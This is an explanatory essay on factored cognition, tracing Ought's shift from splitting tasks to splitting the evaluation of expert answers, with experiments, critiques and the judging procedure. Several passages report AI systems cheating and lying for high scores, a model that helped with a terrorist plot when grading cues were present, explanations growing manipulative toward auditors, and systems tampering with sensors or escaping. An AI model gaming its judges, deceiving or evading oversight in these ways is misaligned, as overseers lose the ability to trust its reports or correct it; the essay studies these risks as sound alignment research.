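# Factored cognition: breaking down the evaluation of expert work instead of the task

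## Delegating open-ended questions to experts who work for a score

Factored cognition is the idea that people or machines can do hard thinking by splitting it into many small, mostly independent pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the whole. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, but the problem it addresses is much older than computers. Anyone who hires a surgeon or funds a laboratory knows less than the people doing the work, yet has to judge whether the work is good.

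Ought, a nonprofit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded after working at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, did much of the early testing. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a $525,000 grant to the new organisation, whose stated mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Ought first had people split up the work of answering a question, but in March 2019 it switched to having them split up the work of judging answers that experts had already given.

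### Closed and open-ended tasks

Some tasks have a built-in test of the result. You can tell who won a game of Go by counting the territory on the board, and whether a company's revenue rose by comparing two numbers. In Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller called such tasks closed and added the example of persuading a man named Bob to buy a book, where all that matters is whether Bob paid.

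Stuhlmüller paired each of these with an open-ended task: designing a great board game, increasing the value that a company creates for society, and finding a book that will help Bob. In an open-ended task, working out what counts as success is part of the work, so no simple check can show whether someone has succeeded. Stuhlmüller said a great board game should be fun and perhaps also bring people together, but then someone has to decide what bringing people together means. What would help Bob depends on what he needs and which kinds of help he would prefer.

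Whether a task is open-ended is separate from how difficult it is. Choosing a birthday present is open-ended, yet most people manage it, while Go is closed and still took computers decades to master. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earns a higher score, so someone or something has to supply the score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that score could come from. An algorithm can compute the score for a game, but a person has to watch and judge whether a car is driven "well". Neither method works for designing a city's transit system, because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a design.

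People then usually substitute a closed question for the open-ended one. In Stuhlmüller's example, Facebook's news feed cannot optimise for what is most valuable to the reader, so it optimises for time spent on the page. Christiano and his co-authors described a more worrying case, in which users' reported satisfaction is a decent guide to long-term benefit until a system starts maximising it. Manipulating the users may then be the easiest way to get a high rating.

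The distinction still shows in training results. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a language model and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of replies to open-ended requests. When rewarded for correct final answers, the model scored 29.9 after training on maths problems and 35.1 after training on questions from many fields. When rewarded by a second model that scored whole replies, it scored 61.2 after training on chat requests, but only 34.3 after training on maths problems. AlpacaEval scores are based on a language model's preference between two replies, so the higher score shows that a judge liked the answers more, not necessarily that they were better. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the nature of open-ended requests, since several different answers may be good and an answer may meet only part of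 a request, which a single pass-or-fail test cannot capture.

### Neither the result nor the reasoning

Stuhlmüller's running example is a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert answers no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another answers yes, because over ten years the surgery will save more money and time than it takes. Both answers sound reasonable, so the person cannot tell which is right and therefore which expert to pay.

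The patient could wait to see how her treatment turns out, but outcomes often take years to appear. Stuhlmüller put the wait at ten years or longer for some choices about which charitable causes to support, and someone still has to interpret what happened. Machines need a great many data points, and Christiano and colleagues remarked that a machine that learned from the long-term health of real transit systems would face a ten-year delay for each one. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that even the criteria for judging scientific exploration may become clear only after extensive experiments. The patient will also see the result of only one choice, so if she has the surgery, she will never learn how well the glasses would have worked.

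If results come too late to judge the answer by, the person who asked the question has to judge the reasoning behind it. But she went to the experts because she lacked their knowledge or the time to answer the question herself, and she would need that same knowledge or time to follow their full reasoning.

The example combines two difficulties that can occur separately. The first is that a good decision about the surgery has no fixed standard, because it depends on how this particular person weighs risk against convenience. The second is that the experts know more medicine than she does. A question about a long article she has not read involves only the second difficulty, because the text determines the answer. Ought started its experiments with judges on questions of this kind and planned to move on to matters of preference later. A good result on reading questions would therefore leave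 the open-ended part of the problem untested.

### Experts who care only about the score

Most doctors care about their patients, but Stuhlmüller asked his audience to imagine experts who care only about the score the asker gives their answer. The score might be money for a human expert, and for a machine it is the reward signal, the number that training pushes up. The question is whether the asker can arrange the scoring so that these experts help her as much as someone who wished her well would.

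"Expert" here means any person or AI system that knows more than the judge and seeks a high score, and the judge is whoever gives the score, whether a person or a weaker model. Assuming that experts seek only a high score is a deliberate simplification. Human experts differ widely in what they know and want things besides money, while an AI system may come out of training with aims that the training did not reward. Stuhlmüller hoped that assuming so little would help him find arrangements that work for both. He called the assumption a starting point and did not expect it to be enough in the end. An expert who wants a high score will be honest if honesty scores best and merely persuasive if persuasion does, so much depends on how well the judge can tell the two apart.

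The idea of experts who work for a score exaggerates how people behave, but it is recognisable. A donor to cancer research wants researchers to rule out dead ends quickly. The researchers want that too, but they also want to publish papers and look impressive, and dropping a dead end early does little to help with either.

There is now some evidence about AI systems, but it is mixed. Paul Christiano argued in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Measured rates of cheating vary widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and found cheating in 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2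 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 10% or more for several other developers' models. Such a test can count only the cheating that its designers know how to recognise.

Researchers at Anthropic instead deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the model cheated readily on graded work but refused to help with a terrorist plot, just as the ordinary version would. It agreed to help when the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made a grader visible in its environment. If that pattern holds more widely, the 2019 assumption describes such a model poorly in general but fairly well when the model has evidence that a judge is scoring its answers, which is the situation Stuhlmüller had in mind.

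### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

Ought hoped that many small efforts could add up to a large one, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces this idea with a thought experiment. A person has a computer and fifteen minutes. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but she can't answer a question about an unfamiliar branch of physics because she can't learn enough in the time. She is then allowed to delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of herself. The copies are as capable and motivated as she is, and each has fifteen minutes by its own clock, but they run so fast that she sees their answers immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The process can be repeated by giving each copy a hundred copies of its own, and so on.

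The total hours grow quickly with each layer. One layer of copies makes 101 workers and about 25 hours of thought. Two layers make 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A third layer takes the total past 250,000 hours, or roughly 125 working years. Yet nobody has thought for more than 15 minutes, and a copy in the bottom layer starts with only the question it was given and whatever it can look up.

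It isn't at all obvious how much of what one mind could do in 125 years can still be done when the work is split among the copies. Long multiplication splits easily, but a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook looks much harder to split, because a student who can solve it has usually spent weeks on the earlier chapters, and no copy has that long. Factored cognition is the general name for arrangements of this kind, with or without the imaginary copies.

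The idea grew out of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI on tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge unaided. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tried, a person splits a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model answer the subquestions in the next round. Their trials used toy problems and a hand-written program in place of the person, so they left open whether people can split real questions. Small pieces with little context were attractive as training data because a machine can imitate only what is recorded. Most of the thinking that somebody does about a problem over a month goes unrecorded, but the record contains much more of what went into an answer if the person had only a few minutes, a short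 question and little other information. Ought knew of no other concrete way to turn deliberation into data, and Ought (2018) added that people who do not know the wider context could supervise such pieces.

### Splitting the answering or splitting the judging

In factored generation, participants produce an answer by breaking a task into easier tasks, delegating those, and using the results to complete the original task. In Ought's example, a participant has to list all the nouns in a sentence.

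In factored evaluation, participants instead break down the work of judging which existing answer is better. In the noun example, the participant sees the same question with two proposed answers and picks one.

The difference between factored generation and factored evaluation looks slight for a list of nouns, but it grows when the answers come from an expert whom the participants could never match. In factored generation, the participants' small contributions have to combine into the answer itself. In factored evaluation, they only have to combine into a verdict on the answer, which can come from anywhere, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. A judge who cannot choose between two answers asks subquestions, and other judges assess the replies in the same way. However, the judge's answers no longer come from copies who want to help her, as in the thought experiment,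 but from an expert who works for a score.

The two forms also train a model differently. Stuhlmüller said the switch was like keeping amplification but replacing imitation learning, in which a model copies examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from a reward. Christiano and his co-authors had also used imitation learning, but they suspected that many important applications would need reinforcement learning.

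Ought did not regard the matter as closed. It called factored evaluation the better research direction "for now" and expected working systems to use both forms, or something else that combined their strengths. The group itself did not last in that shape: Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit, a company that builds a research assistant on language models, and that most of its staff had gone there. Its reasons for the switch, which it set out in an update of October 2019, are four claims that evidence could bear out or overturn:

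- Experts who can generate good answers already exist, so it is wasteful to rebuild their abilities out of small pieces.
- Checking an answer is, in many cases, easier than producing one.
- Splitting up a task of any interesting complexity takes an extremely large tree of smaller tasks.
- Demonstrations show a machine what to do, but do not by themselves score behaviour that departs from them.

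## Breaking down the task: what was tried and what it costs

Ought's complaint about extremely large trees came from experiments on which volunteers spent about 100 hours in the second half of 2018. They spent half of that time on Mosaic, an app that made them split a question into subquestions, and the other half on Relay, which made them stop after ten minutes but let them choose how to hand over their work. Ought called both experiments exploratory because it wanted to learn how to run them before drawing conclusions, though its critics have already drawn some.

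### Mosaic and Relay

A participant in Mosaic opens a workspace, sees a single question, and either answers it or writes subquestions for other participants to open in their own workspaces. In November and December 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, in six of the sessions. Every session except the last had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

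One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long, and because sessions lasted an hour, they finished only a few of the questions they started. An SAT passage is short enough for one reader to keep in mind, so splitting it brought no benefit, and the sessions measured little besides the overhead of dividing the work.

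Some of that overhead came from the set-up. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought moved towards limiting how much each workspace could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. It had planned for a person to hand out the work, but this was harder than expected, so it wrote a scheduler instead. Participants never settled whether someone with time left over for a branch should use it or give it back. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and more hours, and said that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard part.

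In principle, small steps with almost no context can carry out any computation once somebody has found the right steps. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a program that records how people answer questions and reuses their answers. He used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computer program. After those two examples, the program could evaluate every other expression by itself. But nobody has a list of the right steps for understanding a passage of prose.

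Instead of using a tree, Relay had programmers take turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and working code. It ran from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before someone new took over. At the end of the year, Ought counted 98 users, who had made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gives slightly higher totals of 103 players and 48 hours of work, but also reports four solved problems.

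A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for one of these problems. The 281 turns came to an average of about 70 minutes per problem, which is within that range, but nine out of ten problems stayed unsolved. The players spread their turns very unevenly, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five attempts. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone and thought that practised teams might do better. When Goldhaber was later asked what the experiment had shown about factored cognition, he said he could not tell whether the poor results were due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

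The individual chains are more informative than the totals. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and had the right answer after three attempts. On another problem, the answer after thirteen attempts was off by one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler counts as wrong. The longest chain involved 41 players and almost seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because one line of code wrongly marked the first digit of a number as unused. The error survived to the last player because nobody could understand the whole program and search it in ten minutes.

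One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and using the whole turn to read them. The player did best when a predecessor had left a job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was never such a job, because it required understanding both the problem and the code.

### From oracles to an adversary

Suppose every question needs five subquestions and the tree runs four layers below the root question. The tree then has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 workspaces, which take almost 20 hours at 90 seconds each. An experimenter learns nothing from much of that work, because it is obvious in advance that people could split those questions.

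Ought's remedy was the oracle, a participant with all the background information and no time limit who answers a subquestion directly, so nobody has to break it down. If oracles answer four of every five subquestions and the other participants work on only the fifth, the same tree shrinks to five workspaces and 16 oracle answers. The other participants could finish in under eight minutes.

Somebody then has to choose which subquestion to open. If the organisers choose, they may miss the one branch where the method would have failed. In its 2019 update, Ought considered giving the choice to an adversary, who wins by finding a case where decomposition does not work. If an adversary who knows the subject cannot find a branch that breaks the method, there probably is no such branch, and one short path can stand in for all 781 workspaces. This inference depends on how good the adversary is, since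 a careless one could also miss the bad branch.

By this point in the experiment, the oracles supply finished answers, the adversary attacks one of them, and a participant with little context has to work out whether the attack succeeds. Hardly anyone still builds an answer from pieces. Ought remarked that this was already close to factored evaluation, and switched to it.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that judging needs smaller trees than answering, and Ought did not claim so.

 

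By this argument, a test of decomposition that takes little work ends up resembling factored evaluation. A working system could use oracles in the same way only if there are experts who know the answers, so the point about tree size depends on the point about existing skill. Ought found within months that judging also required large trees.

### An infinite bureaucracy

The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew a much harsher lesson in August 2022. He warned readers that his sarcastic post was a one-sided rant, but its argument is serious. He criticised the idea of a tree of people, or of models that imitate people, in which everyone has a little time and passes subproblems down to underlings, and called it an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, but their organisations are incompetent anyway. In his view, these organisations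 lack coordination and clean boundaries between one person's job and the next, and hiring more people doesn't provide either.

Wentworth treated Relay as experimental confirmation of his argument. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone in one turn. This account fits the ten-page documents but not Prize Strings, where the players did build on each other's work. Relay also didn't use the tree structure that Wentworth was attacking. Its players worked one after another on a single shared problem, and Goldhaber and Evans wrote that Relay would matter less if separate subquestions turned out to be important.

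Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about alignment, replied that human organisations are a poor guide to copies of a single person. Economists explain most of the waste in firms and markets by assuming that the participants want different things, whereas copies of one person would want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people that had coordination problems even though hardly anyone was trying to get credit.

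Another commenter supported Wentworth with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which outings to allow, until they started charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price let each person see how much risk an outing imposed on the others. It wasn't meant to prevent cheating, since they all trusted each other's figures. Wei Dai accepted the point but doubted that it would be a problem for a tree with unlimited free labour.

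Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected on more practical grounds that teaching an elaborate way of working to a thousand employees costs a thousand times as much as teaching it to one, whereas a developer can train one model and copy it. Wentworth conceded this, but added that if so much depends on elaborate protocols, somebody ought to be testing them on people now. Shah also pointed to a comment he had written before anyone played Relay, predicting that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns. If a defender of the idea expected the failure, it is weak evidence against the idea.

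Part of Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on his experiment, which was weak. He did not deny that some work, such as assembly-line work, splits well. But a method for supervising AI has to work on almost every problem that matters, and one subproblem that nobody can split without losing something crucial may be enough to make it fail. An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of ten people who had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a fault in the laser was sometimes a change to the algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would not have found that fix.

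The relay results are only weak evidence against judging finished answers. Project Euler confirms at once whether a number is right, so judging the final answer took no effort even on the puzzles that defeated the relay teams. These were closed tasks, however, and open-ended tasks lack such a check. The 41-player chain is more of a problem for Ought, because those players had a nearly working program in front of them and could not find the fault in it, which is a failure of checking. Factored evaluation would give them an opposing expert with a reason to point out the bad line, but its success depends heavily on whether that expert can find it.

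Two of Wentworth's other examples are directly about evaluation. In one, a business owner who knows no law asks a well-meaning lawyer for a contract, and Wentworth expected the result to be worse than if the owner had known the law herself. The lawyer does not know which facts about the business matter, and the owner does not know which ones to mention. Breaking her evaluation of the draft into pieces would help only if one of the pieces happened to reveal the missing fact.

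Wentworth also worried about messages that spread through a tree because they are persuasive. Someone far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the report is gripping enough, each layer passes it up, and in a very large tree there will be many such reports, with the most gripping ones reaching the top. He thought this could happen even if everyone meant well. In factored evaluation the experts earn their score by persuading, so the problem should be worse.

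### A million steps, and a few hard ones

Large trees become possible when the workers are language models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, the smallest possible steps. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

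A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million, so the researchers asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every rival. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and the wrong attempts all agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of completing s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

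With p = 0.999, a lead of three votes gives about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. With p = 0.99, the chance falls to about one in three, but a lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The researchers used a lead of three and a small, cheap model, and discarded overlong or badly formatted answers because these were signs of confusion. The system made every move correctly.

Smaller pieces were cheaper, the opposite of what Mosaic would suggest. When each worker takes a single step, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. When each worker takes several steps at once, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per worker, because long answers seldom match and the voting stalls.

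But Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step. They distinguish execution from insight. They tested execution and, apart from some promising early trials on multiplication, left insight for later. The method also works only if the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one. They think the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way.

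The condition fails in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces a side, it takes 168 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the winning strategy and had it make each move in isolation, with voting. It completed the puzzle in only 16% of runs. The model was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, and extra votes on those moves only confirmed the mistake. Later calls couldn't correct it because each call was given only the current position.

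Their own method lets the model look several moves ahead whenever its first votes disagree, and compares those forecasts with ones made from slightly earlier positions. This raised the success rate to 56%. So the model needed small pieces but also some surrounding context, much as the Relay players did when they faced somebody else's bug. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models make mistakes on largely different moves, which suggests that combining models could help. Models could manage a million easy steps but not 168 steps that included a few hard ones.

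### What splitting adds to a capable worker

Ought thought it wasteful to rebuild existing skill out of small pieces, and some of that skill belongs to systems that never had meaningful pieces. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) cites MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. Its parts have names that suggest separate jobs, but they were trained together to win, and they need not mean anything individually. The essay also concedes that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones, and that nobody knows how to make the structured ones competitive.

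Models have meanwhile become much better at splitting tasks. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2 to break down estimation questions, such as how many cells a certain tiny frog has, and its predictions matched a person's next step 15% of the time. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that commercial systems now split tasks on a large scale, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 can divide a task among up to 300 sub-agents. These systems are not quite factored cognition, since each sub-agent is a powerful model that may work for a long time with plenty of context. But they show what dividing the work adds when a single model is already good.

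The effect of splitting work among agents varies widely with the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could look into filings and news separately, the best kind of team averaged 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 0.568, and the worst kind scored 0.170.

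The Minecraft records show why. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the look-up was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. Their messages used up the budget the agents needed for thinking. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task. Their models date from 2025, but if that pattern holds, splitting the task will help less as models improve.

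*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. Both scored 73.9%, even when the team had two to three times the computing power. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a team of strong agents beat a single agent, but it cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) reports that a better prompt alone can give a single agent part of a team's gain.

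Splitting a task helps when its parts are nearly independent. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), three agents that each planned part of a job for several robots avoided collisions in every run and did better than one agent in charge of all the robots. Six agents on a larger job searched about twice as fast as one, though at a higher total cost. Splitting works less well when the parts depend on each other. *Avalon-M1* describes a project in which 16 agents worked in parallel until they all ran into the same large bug and got in each other's way.

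This supports Ought's decision to take the expert's skill as given. For work that one capable model can do, rebuilding the skill from pieces usually takes more resources and often gains nothing. But Ought wanted to use such systems only for as long as people could evaluate what they produced. The project started from the problem of skilled experts whose answers nobody can judge.

### Near misses and pleasing the judge

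Ought's remaining argument was that demonstrations provide no way to score behaviour that departs from them. A model that copied them perfectly would not need a score, but real models make mistakes, and some are much worse than others. Suppose the demonstrated answer is "Do not take these two drugs together". One model leaves out "not", and another writes "Avoid combining them". A measure that counts shared words would score the first answer higher, even though following it could kill someone.

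Ought pointed out that factored generation therefore needs a measure of how far an answer falls short of the demonstrated one. Factored evaluation provides a measure directly, because a judge can compare two answers and say which is better, even if nobody demonstrated either of them. This argument is correct, but it becomes somewhat weaker as models get better at imitation.

The drawback is that the expert now works for a score, and persuasive answers may score higher than honest ones. A helper that only imitates a person answering a small question has no such reason to flatter the reader. Evaluation is attractive because it allows an expert of unlimited skill and gives every answer a score, but those same features create the risk of being misled.

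Three years later, Ought firmly favored caution. It distinguished process-based systems, in which people understand how the task breaks down and supervise the individual steps of reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts the whole system according to its final results. Before the James Webb Space Telescope launched, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they trusted it because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them. Ought wanted people's trust in AI to have a similar basis.

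Ought gave the familiar reasons that results often come too late and that a system can game any measure of them. It now feared that a sufficiently capable system might find it easier to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that do the measuring than to do what people wanted.

This is in tension with the 2019 plan to use systems trained as a whole for as long as possible, though less than it seems, because Ought's examples of supervising process include judging. For a search engine, Ought suggested breaking the question of whether a result is trustworthy into smaller questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field. For business advice, it suggested that a person rate each proposed action, with help from AI tools, before anyone carries it out. Factored evaluation likewise breaks down the judge's reasoning so that people can inspect each piece, but it does not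 break down the expert's reasoning. In Ought's terms, it is a hybrid in which a process-based judge supervises an expert that may be a black box.

Supervising process also leaves an AI with an incentive to please its supervisors. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, examines a version of the idea put forward by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In that version, an AI proposes one step at a time, people audit some of the proposals, and training never rewards the AI for what happens after it carries out a step. Byrnes argues that this would avoid rewarding an AI for seizing money or influence that later proved useful, but would still train it to get high marks from its auditors. He expects its explanations to grow more elaborate and gradually become manipulative, and even false where the auditors cannot check them.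 He considers that much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

Byrnes also thinks this training would make an AI far less capable. The AI learns only to make its next step look good to an auditor who has not followed the project. It will therefore avoid a step that makes sense only in light of months of earlier work, unless the auditor is willing to retrace most of that work. He thinks Ought's version, which limits how much hidden reasoning each part can do, is less dangerous, but he doubts it could accomplish much.

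Ought conceded part of this in 2022, writing that one could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. It expected strong pressure to train systems that way. An organisation that does so gets the most capable expert available, but then needs a judge that the expert cannot fool.

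## Breaking down the evaluation: how the procedure works

An expert that works for a score will sooner or later find whatever mistakes its judge tends to make. Factored evaluation therefore gives the judge help from other judges. Ought's procedure repeats the same few steps at every level:

1. Two experts each answer a question.
2. A judge reads the question and both answers. If she can tell which answer is better, she picks it, and the expert who gave it earns the reward.
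3. If she can't tell, she writes an easier subquestion.
4. Two experts answer the subquestion. A new judge, who sees only the subquestion and its two answers, picks one of them by starting again at step 2.
5. The first judge receives the winning answer and returns to step 2, where she either chooses or asks something else.

The judge's choice is the reward signal. When the expert is a language model, both answers can be samples from it, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one she picked.

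### The eye surgery question from top to bottom

In Stuhlmüller's example, one expert tells the patient to keep her glasses and another tells her to have the surgery. She can't choose between them, so she first asks which factors she should consider. Ought's write-up of the talk breaks this question down until it reaches one that anybody could answer.

| Question | The two answers | What the judge sees | Who earns the reward |
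|---|---|---|---|
| Should I have laser eye surgery or wear glasses? | No, because of the risk of complications. Yes, because it saves money and time over ten years. | Both answers, and the winning answers to her own subquestions | The expert whose yes or no the patient picks |
| Which factors should I consider? | Appearance, effectiveness and so on. Fraud, mutations and so on. | Both lists, and what other judges accepted about the posts and a clinical trial | The expert whose list the second judge picks |
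| Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | Appearance, cost and risk of complications. Fraud and cancer risk. | Both lists, and the posts | The expert whose list fits the posts better |

The judge at the bottom needs no medical knowledge, because she can read ten posts and see which list matches them. The second judge receives the winning list without reading the posts. She then asks a similar question about the most recent clinical trial, which someone else can answer by reading the trial. If these sources cover appearance and effectiveness but not mutations, she can easily choose between her two lists of factors.

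The patient now knows which factors matter. She still has to ask how surgery and glasses compare on them, and then what to decide given the comparison. Each question starts a new contest with its own judge.

Her last question is harder to delegate because the right decision depends on her preferences. A judge who sees only the comparison doesn't know how much the patient minds a small risk to her eyesight. The patient has to include her preferences in the question or make that part of the decision herself. Christiano and colleagues had the same difficulty when working out how to compare two designs for a transit system. Someone who has good answers about usefulness, cost and risk must still decide which risks are acceptable. The researchers hoped that a model would learn such value judgements from the way people combined the answers.

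The example also works better as an illustration than as medical advice. Ten Reddit posts show what people talk about, which may not be what matters most. Somebody also has to decide which ten are the most relevant, and a dishonest expert could bias that selection.

### Why the better answer should win

The argument for the procedure is a proof by induction that starts at the bottom of the tree. Suppose every judge there picks the better answer because she can check it directly. The judges one level up then receive only good answers to their subquestions. If those answers are enough to settle their own questions, the judges also choose correctly, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root question.

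An expert who knows that the judges will choose correctly has no reason to give a bad answer, because it would lose to any rival with a better one. If both experts planned to give bad answers, either could win by switching to a better one. An expert who cares only about the score should therefore look for the best answer it can find, just as one who wanted to help would. The same applies to subquestions, although an expert who answers at several levels may be tempted to lose a subquestion on purpose if a false answer there would help it win a larger question. If the judges are reliable, they pass the rival's better answer up the tree instead of the false one.

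The argument assumes that breaking down the questions eventually produces ones that a judge can answer without expertise. Stuhlmüller demonstrated this with Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A judge who had not read the Wikipedia article had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One answer was that it failed because of fundamental problems with the approach, and the other was that it failed because military commanders opposed it. An expert defended the plan by arguing that the television show *MythBusters* had proved such a boat possible. Further questions about the strength of this argument led to the question of whether the presenters had doubted that the method would work at full scale. The last judge could choose between two quotations from the article without understanding the project. One said that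 the material was bulletproof, and the other said that the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way.

Questions about what somebody should do may not break down into anything a judge can look up. The branch then ends when a judge feels sure, even though she may be wrong.

The subquestions also have to cover whatever decides the main question, because judges can answer every subquestion correctly and still accept a false conclusion if nobody asks the one that would expose it. In Ought's (2020) experiment on film reviews, an expert claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. As support, the expert argued that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. None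 of the supporting points connected the excitement to the politics, but the judges overlooked the gap. The opposing expert could respond only with quotations from the review, and no quotation would have shown the judges that this connection was missing.

Finally, some expert has to offer the better answer, since the judge can only choose between the answers she gets. Stuhlmüller explained that the organisers of Ought's experiments arranged this by telling one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible. They told the other to trick the judge with an answer that anyone who had read the whole article would recognise as wrong, and rewarded that expert for succeeding. They relied on the honest expert to follow instructions without a reward.

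In training, no one is assigned the role of honest expert. Both answers may come from the same model, and both may be wrong. If so, the judge rewards the less bad one. This is still useful for training because the model's answers should improve over many rounds. But if the question was a subquestion, the judge of the question above it receives a wrong answer that was chosen as the better of two.

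### The cost of opening every branch

If each judge asks three subquestions and there are four levels below the root question, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions, but a path from top to bottom contains only 5. With b subquestions per question and d levels below the root, the tree has (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) questions and a path has d + 1. With three subquestions per question and ten levels, the tree has 88,573 questions and a path has 11.

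When the procedure follows only one path, the patient still wants answers to all three of her subquestions, but a second judge examines only one of them, and she takes the other two answers on trust. If this happens at every level, the path involves 13 questions, of which the judges examine 5 and accept unexamined answers to the other 8. The effort needed to settle one complete tree is enough to follow about 24 paths, which could each start from a different root question. Training needs feedback on many questions, so settling each one completely would take too much effort.

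Opening only some branches can still discourage false answers, provided that the experts don't know in advance which ones a judge will open. Random checks are a weak deterrent in a large tree, however. Suppose that one false answer among the 81 at the bottom is enough to win the root question. A randomly chosen path reaches it only once in 81 attempts. If the lie gains the expert g points when nobody notices and costs it L points when a judge exposes it, lying stops being worthwhile only when

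L/81 > 80g/81, or L > 80g.

A penalty eighty times the prize would be hard to use, because judges make mistakes and would sometimes impose it on an honest expert. A rival expert who knows where the false answer is can lead the judge to it much more often than chance would. Ought later relied on this in a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed on one path to explore.

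Iterated amplification saves even more work because nobody builds the tree. Christiano and colleagues split each training question only once per round and let the current model answer the subquestions immediately. At first those answers were useless, but the model learned to answer the questions that needed no help, and could then help with slightly harder ones. Stuhlmüller thought the tree had to stay implicit because a full one would probably be exponentially large. Factored evaluation can use the same shortcut by letting the model answer most subquestions unchecked and occasionally giving one to a judge.

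Christiano and his co-authors tried five toy problems, using a program in place of a person. The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per problem, while ordinary training from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. They expected realistic tasks to need far more decisions, but still thought that splitting a question would be easier to teach than answering it.

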